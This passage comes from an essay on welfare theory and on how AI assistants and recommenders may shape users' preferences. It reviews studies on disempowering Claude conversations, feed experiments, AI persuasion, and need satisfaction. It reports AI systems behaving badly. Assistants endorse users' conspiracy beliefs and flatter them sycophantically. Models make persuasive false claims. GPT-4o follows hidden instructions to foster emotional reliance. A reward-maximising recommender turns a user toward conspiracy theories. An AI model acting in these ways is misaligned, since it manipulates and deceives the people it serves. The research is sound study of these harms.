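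| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of a person's preferences stays below a set level | Wanting a session tonight doesn't keep defeating her wish to make friends |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, the person would not much prefer that things had gone differently | After a year, she approves of how she spent it |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay within a set distance of where they would otherwise have gone | She doesn't come to want far more sessions than she would have without encouragement |
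| Epistemic integrity | Beliefs that shape her preferences don't become less accurate | She doesn't come to think that her colleagues dislike her |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | If it is unclear what she wants, her options stay open | Her colleagues still invite her to dinner |

The limit on influence is the easiest to put into numbers. Kanwal and Tran compare the preferences a person is expected to have with the system to those she would have under some baseline, such as a system that does very little. They limit both the gap at each moment and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose Ana would always have wanted two evenings a week with a plainer assistant, but with this one she wants two, three, four and then five in successive months. The gaps are 0, 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6. If the limits were 2 at any moment and 5 in total, the assistant would exceed both in the fourth month.

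But a tutoring system that gave a pupil a lasting taste for reading might also produce a gap of 1 every month. The total would again reach 6 after six months, and it would keep growing for as long as the pupil enjoyed books. The formula measures how much a system changes someone, not whether the change is good. Kanwal and Tran partly allow for this by letting the baseline vary, so in education it might be a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit someone whose existing preferences involve addiction or violence, and that their framework needs further value judgements about which changes are improvements. They present the framework as a sketch and leave others to choose the limits, the distance measure and the baseline.

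### What people approve of

Filtering preferences would be simpler if people usually approved only of things they would endorse on reflection. Companies could then rely on ratings.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports a test of this on Twitter, comparing tweets chosen by engagement-based ranking with the most recent tweets in chronological order. Users were asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They rated the engagement-ranked tweets higher, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average engagement-ranked tweet would rate higher than about 52 per cent of the chronological ones, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The engagement-ranked tweets also made users feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better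 about their own side.

The researchers then built a third timeline that ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, and a smaller share of its tweets expressed animosity than in the engagement-based timeline. So asking people what they want can produce a noticeably different feed from watching what they do. But users gave their answers one tweet at a time, and Twitter may already have influenced their tastes. Users can also say they want more tweets like this one without approving, on reflection, of how much time they spend on Twitter.

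*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) treats people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't true to their own values, or act against those values. This definition is close to the filters described above and doesn't mention needs. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower someone, since a transcript seldom shows what a user really values or does next.

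About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude agreed that family members and government agencies were conspiring against the user. Severe potential to distort values or actions was even rarer. But moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, which Ana would mostly talk about.

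Sharma and colleagues checked whether users liked such conversations using a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have actually adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average where users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values. In the main study, for example, some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

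People's approval therefore seems least reliable when they don't know that anything has gone wrong. The low ratings for regretted actions are less informative than they look, because the researchers identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret. Only some users rate conversations, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. A thumbs up a few seconds after an answer is also not reflective endorsement. The results are evidence against using ratings in place of a filter, but not against the filters themselves.

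Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then use it to train the assistant. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and had the preference model choose among up to 32 answers to each. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it. Training on predicted approval might not make this problem much worse, at least on prompts like these, but it wouldn't solve the problem.

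### When a system shapes the approval

Suppose that after a year Ana does take a week off to think hard about her life, and decides that she approves of her evenings. Throughout that year, the assistant has been telling her that friendships are exhausting and that it takes unusual self-knowledge to do without them. A system that can shape what Ana wants can presumably also shape which of her desires she approves of.

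The reflective endorsement constraint in Kanwal and Tran's framework can't prevent this by itself, because it evaluates the year using the preferences Ana has at the end. Carroll and colleagues showed that a system scored this way has an incentive to convert Bob to conspiracy theories. Asking whether Ana also approves of the standards she used in her reflection leaves the same problem, since the assistant could have influenced those too. At some point, somebody has to judge which ways of coming to approve of one's life are acceptable, and that judgment can't rest on Ana's own approval.

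Defenders can accept this and reply that the outside standard need only limit how preferences are formed, leaving people free to prefer what they like. Under such a standard, an assistant should not deceive its users, exploit their distress or cut them off from other people's opinions. These rules require much less agreement about how to live than a list of needs would. A monk and a stockbroker could accept them even if they agreed on nothing else about how to live, because both need true beliefs to get what they want.

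Defenders can also combine the filters so that each makes up for another's weakness. If Ana approves of her evenings only because the assistant has misled her about her colleagues, her approval doesn't count, however sincere it is. Someone, preferably her sister rather than the assistant, could ask for her view before she starts using the assistant, after some months of use, and after several weeks without it. If Ana gave the same answer each time, it would be hard to dismiss it as something the assistant had taught her. This is a good reply in many practical cases, including Bob's.

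Correcting preferences works less well against influence that involves no deception. An assistant that is always patient and available and never needs anything in return may make ordinary people seem tiresome by comparison. Ana could understand how this happened and still find that she no longer enjoys dinner with her colleagues. Her values have changed, and no fact she could learn would show that her old ones were better.

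A defender could answer that nothing has gone wrong, because people also change when they marry, emigrate or find religion, and change alone doesn't usually make them worse off. This is the consistent answer, but it means accepting that Ana may be doing well with no friends. The defender could instead say that the assistant has changed her too much. But then someone has to decide how much change is too much, and it is hard to see how they could do that without some idea of what a person ought to keep.

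### Sound judgement and adequate options

The thin standard may also require more than its defenders admit. People don't reflect well if they have barely slept for a month, live in constant fear or never went to school. Harsanyi requires a person to be in a state of mind suited to rational choice, and this condition overlaps with autonomy, one of Doyal and Gough's two basic needs. So before anyone can tell whether Ana's preferences should count, they have to check that she has much of what is on an ordinary list of needs.

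Sharma and colleagues make an exception of this kind. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI system risks disempowering them if it substitutes its judgements for theirs. But they think immediate safety should come before empowerment when a user is in an acute crisis. Most people in a crisis would probably be glad of the help later, as a defender of filtered preferences can point out. But an assistant responding to a suicidal user has to act before it knows what that person will later endorse, and it acts on the assumption that staying alive matters to nearly everyone.

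The same thing happens with options. Once Ana's colleagues have stopped inviting her, her alternative to the assistant on most evenings is silence. She could approve of using it with full information, no mistakes and no manipulation, as a prisoner might sincerely approve of his only book. To explain what is missing, a defender has to say that approval counts only if a person has adequate alternatives. "Adequate" most naturally means having access to the sorts of thing that matter in most lives, and human company would be near the top of any list of them. It can't mean having every possible alternative, because nobody has that. It could mean having the alternatives Ana would like, but after a year without invitations she may no longer want any.

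Some of the proposals bring in such standards openly. Kanwal and Tran want a system to try to increase well-being, which they define as including "objective dimensions of human flourishing" as well as satisfied preferences. Brown wants people to form desires that they endorse and that will also lead them to flourish in ways suited to them individually.

The theory still differs from a needs baseline. Its filters treat sleep, schooling and company as conditions for trusting what someone wants, while a baseline treats lacking them as a way of being badly off. If Scanlon's monument builder is clear-headed and well informed and has plenty of other options, his preference for stone over food passes every filter, and the theory implies that the stone would do him more good. Under a needs baseline, he still has a stronger claim on strangers for the food.

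The difference matters for ordinary hunger too. A woman who has missed several meals can usually think clearly enough to know she wants to eat. If food mattered only because hungry people reason badly, she would have no unmet need until her judgement began to fail. A preference theory can still explain why she is badly off, because she wants food and has none. It can't explain why Ana would be badly off if she reflects clearly, knows the facts, and could still go to dinner but doesn't want to. A defender of needs can say Ana is badly off, but only if going without company harms people who don't miss it.

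## Evidence on how far recommenders and assistants change what people want

Ana and Bob, the man whose feed turned him into a conspiracy theorist, are both invented. Cases like theirs help test a theory of welfare, but they can't show how much real software changes what people want. Researchers have run large experiments on feeds and chatbots, though most measured something other than desire, such as how long people used an app or how they felt about an opposing political party.

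### Five things a system can change

The results are easier to compare if we separate five things a system can change. They range from what people see, which a company can alter in an afternoon, to what people value, which may take years to change, if it changes at all.

| Level | What changes | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | What the system puts in front of people | The app sends her a reminder every evening instead of once a week |
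| Behaviour | What people click, watch, buy or give | She opens the app more often |
| Belief | What people think is true, including their opinions on public questions | She thinks her colleagues invite her to dinner out of pity |
| Taste | What people like and want for its own sake | She would rather talk to the assistant than to a friend, even when both are available |
| Settled values | What people think matters in a life, year after year | She no longer thinks friendship is important |

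A change at one level needn't cause a change at the next. A shop that moves its biscuits next to the till will sell more of them, even though nobody likes biscuits more than before. A man might come to love opera but go no more often because he can't afford the tickets. Only lasting changes in taste or values clearly count as preference shaping. A false belief can also make someone want a thing, but correcting the belief should usually remove the want, as it would for a man who wants a sugar tablet because he thinks it's an antibiotic.

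### Preferences that form when someone asks

Psychologists studied how preferences change long before recommenders existed. Kanwal and Tran review early experiments in which people chose between two options and afterwards valued the chosen one more, and the rejected one less, than before. This suggests that choosing a thing can make a person like it more.

Some of this effect could be an illusion. Suppose a woman rates two mugs 6 out of 10, although she slightly prefers the blue one. She picks the blue mug, then rates it higher when asked again. Her choice may have revealed what she already liked rather than changed it. To rule this out, an experimenter needs a comparison group who rate the mugs twice before they choose. According to Kanwal and Tran, later research found that choices change preferences mostly when the original preferences are weak or uncertain. Someone new to a city who hasn't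 worked out how she likes to spend her evenings may be easier to influence than someone with thirty years of habits.

Asking people what they want can also affect the answer. Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and others argued that people often construct a preference when asked instead of recalling one they already hold. People may rank the same options differently depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or name a price. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, although the probabilities were the same.

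This makes small effects hard to interpret. A rating that a recommender displays can influence the rating a consumer then gives. If an app predicts that a viewer will give a film four stars, and she does, she may have enjoyed the film more because of the prediction. Or she may have had no exact rating in mind and used the number on the screen as a starting point. In the second case, the app has changed her answer but not her taste, and has added a misleading rating to its own data.

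### A sleep reminder that increased night-time use

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned a tenth of its users to a treatment group. When one of these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign week, the recommender added a small bonus to the reminder clips' scores until one appeared in that user's feed.

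In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of the treated users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the treated users spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app at night and 2.2 per cent more overall. The extra night use shrank after the campaign but was still 3.6 per cent in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some people would enjoy celebrity videos. It rarely showed these people such videos, so it collected little data about their response, and its estimate stayed low. The reminders produced the missing data. Afterwards, treated users' feeds contained slightly more games, anime and sport, which tended to appeal to the same people as celebrity content, and slightly fewer videos about books, cars and farming. The shifts were small. Games, for example, rose from 3.9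 to about 4.1 per cent of recommended videos.

On this explanation, the campaign changed people's exposure and behaviour but not their tastes. The recommender just became better at finding what they already liked. This is plausible because the effects continued after the reminders stopped and extended to categories that no celebrity had mentioned. But treated users also played a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category. The recommender could have been choosing better videos within each category, or users could have become keener to watch. It is hard to tell which from viewing logs.

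The size of the effect also calls for some caution. Only about 16% of treated users saw a reminder because of the campaign. If the half-minute reminders caused the whole difference, they nearly doubled night use among those people in the first week. Luo and colleagues describe the effects as unusually large for such a small change to the feed, and repeating the experiment on another platform would help.

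The result matters for a needs baseline even if nobody's tastes changed. People need sleep, and extra time on an app at three in the morning probably replaces some of it, though Luo and colleagues didn't measure how long anyone slept. A recommender can affect whether people meet a need just by serving an existing desire more efficiently, and anyone who looked only for changed desires would miss that effect.

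### Experiments on political feeds

Much of the research that measures more than behaviour concerns politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. In separate experiments, they put posts in chronological order, reduced the number of reshared posts, and showed people less from sources they already agreed with. According to results published in 2023, each change noticeably altered what people saw but hardly affected their political attitudes or their hostility towards the other party.

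*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a less reassuring explanation for this result, which many readers took as good news about feeds. Turning off a ranked feed shows what happens when people stop using it, but not how it affected them when they started. If those early effects last, turning the feed off will change nothing.

The researchers paid active US users of X to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either the platform's ranked feed or its chronological one, and 4,965 finished. About a quarter had previously chosen the chronological feed, and the experiment switched some of them to the ranked one. Compared with similar people who stayed on the chronological feed, this group's opinions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average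 person who switched was more conservative than about 55 per cent of those who stayed. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The ranked feed showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some began following them. People who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts they had found there, so their chronological feed still showed posts from many of the same people. A system can therefore keep influencing people after they stop using it, through choices they made themselves.

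But the evidence that the effect lasts is indirect. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people while they were still on their assigned feeds, so they didn't observe whether opinions that shifted under the ranked feed stayed shifted after it was gone. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users. The results held when the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

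Some survey questions came close to measuring what people want. Participants ranked policy areas by priority, which is a stated preference. Those who switched to the ranked feed gave more weight to issues such as crime, immigration and inflation, but they didn't become more likely to identify as Republicans or more hostile to the other side. In a summary of the research, the University of St.Gallen suggests that deeper political identities may take longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. That may be right, but we would see the same result if feeds never changed such identities.

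Other researchers have changed feeds without a platform's help, using browser extensions that reorder posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a week-long experiment of this kind with 1,256 people on X. For some participants, the extension moved down posts that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules, and for others it added more of them. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), feelings towards the other party rose by 2.1 degrees when these posts were moved down and fell by 2.5 when more were added. People shown more hostile posts also said they felt angrier and sadder while scrolling, but this effect had gone by the time of a survey after the experiment. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

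The longest of these experiments is Stray, Baker and colleagues' *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which covered 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. It tested five ways of promoting constructive posts, such as ones that supporters of both parties would find valuable. Taken together, these methods narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. They reduced a broader index of polarization by 0.03 standard deviations, which would leave the average treated person less polarized than about 51 per cent of the control group.

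On this evidence, changing people's feeds for months affected their feelings no more than the week-long change tested by Piccardi and colleagues. The two interventions differed, and Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers, while participants' phones still showed the usual ranking. But if small daily effects on feelings added up, we might have expected a larger total after half a year. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effects had levelled off before their final measurements.

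Feelings about a political party are also a poor proxy for desires in general. Many people have held theirs for decades and hear about politics from many sources. The political experiments can't show whether other desires, such as a taste for a certain kind of music or a preferred way of spending Sunday, are easier to change. They may be much easier, because people have less invested in them and fewer sources compete to influence them.

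### Arguments with a chatbot

An assistant can answer a user's own objections, whereas a feed can only choose among posts that other people wrote. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a human or AI persuader. The conversations typically lasted about fourteen minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

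The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They picked the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points more than that. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy and talked to a model, 48 per cent ended up supporting it.

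The models' advantage seems to have come from the number of claims they made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up.

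This weakens Hayek's argument that other consumers will offset a producer's influence. A neighbour may be unable to counter a system that can make about 37 checkable claims in 15 minutes, when even the coached debaters made fewer than five. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested models against strangers, not against someone like Ana's sister, who has known her all her life and can visit her in person.

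Unusually for research of this kind, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants, typically after ten months. Among the people they reached, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the effect of a single conversation on people's opinions had therefore worn off, but some of the AI models' effect remained.

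They also tested whether conversations could change what people do with their money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or a professional canvasser. Compared with a conversation on another subject, the canvassers raised 6.6p more per person and the model raised 21.3p more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered them a new chance to donate, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

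If the conversations had made people more generous, or made them care more about the charity, we would expect some trace of this in the second decision. More likely, the model was good at getting people to give on the day without changing what they cared about. The study could still have missed a small lasting effect, since the data are compatible with people who had talked to the model giving up to 5p more than those who had talked to the canvassers.

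### Hidden aims and easy agreement

Hackenburg and colleagues' models argued openly for a position, but an assistant that gives everyday advice might influence people without seeming to argue. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss an ordinary problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. One of the problems was Ana's, feeling lonely and having no one to talk to. For some participants, the assistant had secret instructions to encourage emotional reliance on AI or to serve some other interest of its owner. For others, it had secret instructions to encourage independence, or no hidden instructions.

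Participants rated a related belief, such as whether AI can provide emotional support, from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 3.3 points, but the typical participant's rating hardly changed, and the changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22. The average combines results from assistants that were pushing in opposite directions, so it could conceal larger effects in each direction. Shen and colleagues asked for the second rating straight after the conversation, so their results don't show whether any of the shifts lasted.

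They also tried several existing tools for detecting manipulation in text, but almost none of the tools' scores were clearly related to how much people's beliefs had changed. The best predictor was a general rating of how persuasive the assistant had been, with a correlation of only 0.14. This makes it hard to estimate influence from transcripts, as Sharma and colleagues did for Claude, because how manipulative a conversation looks may be a poor guide to its effect.

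Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues that comes closer to measuring changes in preferences. Participants faced financial and emotional decisions, and those whose assistant had a hidden manipulative aim moved towards options that were worse for them. An assistant given only the aim was nearly as effective as one also given explicit psychological tactics. A shift towards a worse option needn't mean that people's tastes changed, since it can also come from a false belief about what the option offers.

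An assistant can also influence people by agreeing with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or takes their side too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live study in which people who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship in question. They also rated the model's answers higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

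Ana could easily be in this position. If she complains to the assistant that a colleague was rude to her at dinner, and it agrees warmly, she may be less inclined to accept the next invitation and more inclined to spend that evening with the assistant. Each step would be small, and nobody would need to plan it. But the study measured only a belief and some intentions. Saying that one will return to a chatbot is weak evidence of dependence, which would take months to develop. A later section discusses dependence and habit.

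### From one conversation to a year of them

These experiments leave little doubt that recommenders change what people do, and they show fairly clearly that feeds and chatbots can change opinions. The evidence on tastes is much thinner. The change in how X users ranked policy priorities is perhaps the closest to a measured change in what people want, and nobody has shown that it lasted. There is almost no evidence on settled values, apart from the finding that party loyalty didn't change over seven weeks.

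The idea that a system would learn to change people's tastes because doing so raises its score rests mainly on mathematical models. Carroll and colleagues calculated what a reward-maximising system would do to Bob, and the finding that a recommender could make opinions more extreme also came from solving equations. The Chinese sleep campaign supports part of this idea, since a real recommender used its own data to increase night-time viewing. But if Luo and colleagues are right, it did so by discovering people's existing tastes rather than creating new ones.

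Even so, the effect on tastes may not be small. Most of the chatbot experiments tested a single conversation, but Ana has one every evening. If each conversation moved her by a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale, and the effects lasted and added up, she would move by more than 36 points in a year. A single-session experiment would never detect a tenth of a point. Whether such effects add up is unknown. Earlier effects might fade as fast as new ones arrive, or the assistant might run out of new things to say.

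### A study that could show a change in desire

To find out, researchers would need to observe people for much longer and take the system away at the end. They might recruit a few thousand adults who have never used a companion assistant and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would get an assistant trained by its developer to keep people talking, another a plainer assistant, and the third none. Trials of companion chatbots have already used parts of this design, mostly to study loneliness and well-being, which the next section covers.

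Measuring desire would take more than a questionnaire, because the questions can affect the answers. The researchers could offer real choices, such as a free dinner with acquaintances or an evening with any assistant the participant likes, with equal effort required for both. They would do this before the study, several times during the year, and again three and six months after everyone had lost access. The last two measurements matter most, because a participant who turns down dinners while she has the assistant may be doing what is convenient, but one who still turns them down six months after losing it has probably changed.

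The researchers would then have to find out what kind of change it was. If participants avoid dinners because they wrongly believe their colleagues dislike them, the researchers could show them otherwise and see whether they start accepting invitations. Those who start accepting had been kept away by a false belief. Those who know they would be welcome and have friends to see, but still prefer to stay in, are more likely to have changed their tastes. Even some of these participants may still want company but have lost the confidence or social skills for it, so it would help to ask whether they would go if it felt easier.

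A study like this would be expensive, and giving people a product to see whether it makes them less interested in their friends raises an obvious ethical objection. Companies that already test versions of their products on large groups of users could do some of the work at lower cost. The sleep campaign had a randomly chosen control group and followed people for two months, but it would have been far more informative with a survey about what they wanted to be doing at 3 a.m.

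Even a good experiment of this kind would miss one way that wants change. Most people around the participants would have no assistant, so the participants would still be invited to dinner. If most of a city took up assistants at once, invitations would become rarer for everyone, including people who had never used an assistant. Some people might then stop wanting company because it was harder to find, as Elster's fox stopped wanting the grapes it couldn't reach. A comparison between users and non-users in the same city would show no difference, because the change would affect both groups.

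## Evidence on whether unmet needs harm people who do not want them met

If the people in Ana's city stopped wanting company, they might be no worse off for having less of it. Or isolation might still harm them, just as a lack of vitamin C harmed sailors whether or not they wanted fruit. The answer depends on what happens to people who go without things they don't want, so philosophers can't settle it by defining "need" more carefully.

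### How to test for a need

Researchers could look at people who have little company and compare those who value it with those who don't. If only those who value company do badly without it, companionship is probably just a desire that many people share. If both groups do about equally badly, companionship is more like vitamin C, which people need whether or not they want it.

The obvious experiment would isolate people for a year, and no ethics committee would allow it. Psychologists therefore mostly use questionnaires, which ask people how much they have of something, how much they want it and how well they are doing. They then fit an equation such as this one:

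*W = a + b × S + c × D + d × (S × D)*

S is how much someone has of the thing in question, and D is how much they desire it, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Each one-unit increase in S goes with a rise in well-being of b + d × D. If b is 0.4 and d is 0.2, someone with an average desire for company gains 0.4 from each one-unit increase, while someone whose desire is two standard deviations below average gains nothing. Those who think unmet needs harm people whether or not they want them met expect d to be close to zero.

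Even a d of zero wouldn't refute every preference theory. A man who doesn't care for company presumably still wants to avoid depression. If isolation depresses him, a preference theorist can say that he has an instrumental need for company. But then neither he nor a developer could find out whether he needs company by asking whether he wants it.

### Self-determination theory

Much of the relevant research comes from self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. It proposes that everyone has three basic psychological needs. Relatedness is intimacy and genuine connection with other people. Competence is feeling effective and able to achieve one's goals. Autonomy is acting willingly rather than under pressure, which differs from both independence and the mental competence that Doyal and Gough called autonomy. A man acts autonomously when he follows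 his father's advice because he values it, but not when he moves out because his friends shame him into it.

Under the theory, people in different cultures can meet the same need in different ways. In one culture people may feel autonomous when they follow the advice of those close to them, and in another when they make up their own minds. The claim is only that people everywhere do better when they feel autonomous, whatever gives them that feeling.

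Its opponents think that people learn what to value from their culture, and that they benefit mainly or only from getting those things. On this view, a company that taught people not to care about friendship would also spare them most of the harm of having no friends.

People with a dismissive avoidant attachment style, who prize independence and regard close relationships as unimportant, are a useful test case. Mauricio Carvallo and Shira Gabriel found in 2006 that such people still benefit from feeling accepted. This seems to count against the view that people benefit only from what they value. But some of them may say they don't care about others because they have been hurt, and still want acceptance badly.

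### Students in four countries

In *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014) tested the two views against each other. In their first study, almost 700 young people in Belgium and China rated statements about how far they had each of the three things, such as feeling close to people who mattered to them, and rated how important each was to them. The researchers measured well-being by self-esteem and the absence of depressive symptoms.

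The second study surveyed 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. This time the researchers asked how much students would like changes in their lives that would bring more autonomy, relatedness or competence. They used data from half the students to develop a new questionnaire and data from the other 526 to test their hypotheses, and they adjusted for income and for satisfaction with health and finances.

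The table gives the main results. A link of 0.4 means that people one standard deviation higher on a need scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on well-being, with the other two needs held constant. The "change" columns give d, which is how much the link grew with each step in valuing or desiring the need.

| Need | Link with well-being (Belgium and China) | Change with valuing | Link with vitality (four countries) | Change with desire |
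|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Relatedness | 0.04, not significant | 0.05 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Competence | 0.41 | −0.02 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

None of the six changes was statistically significant. In the second study, the researchers calculated these changes for a combined measure of well-being that included vitality. They also measured need frustration, which goes beyond lacking something. For example, a person with no plans this week lacks relatedness, but her need for it is frustrated if her friends shut her out. Frustration of each need was associated with more depressive symptoms, most strongly for relatedness, and the students' desires again made no significant difference.

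The nonsignificant result for relatedness could still hide a real effect, but probably only a small one. Judging by the estimate and its reported p-value, the true change was probably no more than about 0.03 for each standard deviation of desire. For someone whose desire for closer relationships was two standard deviations below average, the link would then weaken by only about 0.06, from roughly 0.22. The autonomy data are less decisive and are compatible with a change of about 0.15.

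The bigger problem is that the questions may not have identified people who really didn't want these things. In the first study, hardly anyone seems to have been indifferent to other people. Belgian students rated the importance of relatedness 4.68 out of 5 on average, and Chinese students rated it 4.40. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who don't value company. Relatedness also had no independent link with well-being once the researchers controlled for the other two needs, so there was hardly any link that could have varied with how much students valued it.

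Answers in the second study varied much more, but the questions were about wanting *more* than students already had. A student with a loving family might report no desire to feel closer to people because she already felt close to them, so her low score would not show that she could do without her family. The results fit this reading, since students whose needs were better met tended to report less desire for change.

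The questionnaire measured frustrated relatedness partly with the statement "I feel excluded from the group I want to belong to." Someone who didn't want to belong to any group would have no reason to agree, however isolated he was. The questionnaire is therefore poor at detecting harm in people who lack the desire, which may be why the sceptic can accept most of these results. They suggest that ordinary differences in how much people want company don't matter much, but Ana, after a year of turning down dinners, could be well outside the ordinary range.

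Another suggestion by Chen and colleagues would complicate any such test. In their data, people who wanted a need met more fully tended to be going without it, while people who valued it highly tended to have it met already. They think that frustration may at first make people crave what they lack, but that if it goes on for long enough, people may come to think the need unimportant, as Elster's fox does with the grapes. If they are right, the absence of company has already changed some of the people who say they don't value it.

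### Motives that people don't report

People may also be wrong about what they want. Motive disposition theory, an older tradition in psychology, tries to measure motives indirectly by asking people to make up stories about ambiguous pictures. Someone whose characters keep making friends scores high for affiliation. Schüler, Baumann and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit motives and basic psychological needs*, explain that this theory focuses on how people differ in "wanting", while self-determination theory holds that they do not differ in "needing". Motive disposition theory predicts that people benefit most from situations that match their motives, so a sociable person should get more out of a party than a less sociable one.

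Sheldon and Schüler (2011), in *Wanting, having, and needing*, brought the two theories together and, according to Chen and colleagues, found some support for each. People with a stronger achievement or affiliation motive benefited more from feeling competent or connected on outcomes tied to one activity, such as how absorbed they became during a sports course. But motive strength didn't affect how much they gained in general well-being. Chen and colleagues add that where researchers in this tradition had found differences, people with weak motives still benefited, but less.

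This is a sensible division. A woman with little desire for company may enjoy a dinner less than her sociable colleague does, yet a year without dinners may harm her just as much. The division would also explain how someone could have a good reason to decline each invitation and still end up lacking something. The evidence isn't fully independent, though, because Kennon Sheldon worked on both this research and the four-country study. Deci and Ryan also worked on the four-country study.

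### Needs in 123 countries

University students are not representative of people in general, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), by Louis Tay and Ed Diener, used a much broader sample of 60,865 people in 123 countries, who answered the Gallup World Poll between 2005 and 2010. The questions covered food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and control over one's own time.

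People who had these needs met reported higher well-being in every region of the world. Meeting basic needs such as food was most closely linked to how people evaluated their lives overall, while social support and respect were most closely linked to how often they felt good. Tay and Diener also found that each need's link with well-being was largely the same whether or not the other needs were met. In a summary from the University of Illinois News Bureau, Diener called Abraham Maslow's theory of needs largely correct, with the important exception that people can have good relationships even when they lack food or safety.

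Tay and Diener didn't ask whether people wanted these things, so they couldn't carry out the test directly. Their results do count against the idea that social support matters only where a culture values it, since cultures across 123 countries presumably differ widely in what they value. But hardly any culture teaches people to do without friends and family altogether. If nearly everyone wants them, both theories predict a universal link.

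Tay and Diener also found that people evaluated their own lives more highly if they lived in a country where others had their needs met, even after accounting for whether their own needs were met. So a survey that covers only Ana's circumstances could miss part of what she loses if everyone around her becomes isolated.

### Wanting and liking

The brain seems to produce more than one kind of desire, though questionnaires measure desire as one thing. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting, the motivation to pursue a reward, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. He studied liking in rats by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human babies do, and gape at bitter ones.

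Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the reward areas of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved with food all around them if nobody had fed them, yet they licked their lips at sugar just as before. Mice with unusually high levels of dopamine, by contrast, went after a sweet reward more eagerly but showed no sign of enjoying it more. Robinson and Berridge proposed that addiction works similarly. Drugs, in their account, sensitize the brain's system for wanting, so a person craves a drug more but enjoys it no more, or even less.

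The animal evidence bears on Heathwood's doubt that anyone could crave the injections in Parfit's drug case without enjoying them, because it suggests that something close to this can happen. However, wanting in Berridge's sense is narrower than desire in the ordinary sense. A smoker may reach for the packet without any considered wish to smoke, and a theory based on considered wishes needn't count that urge.

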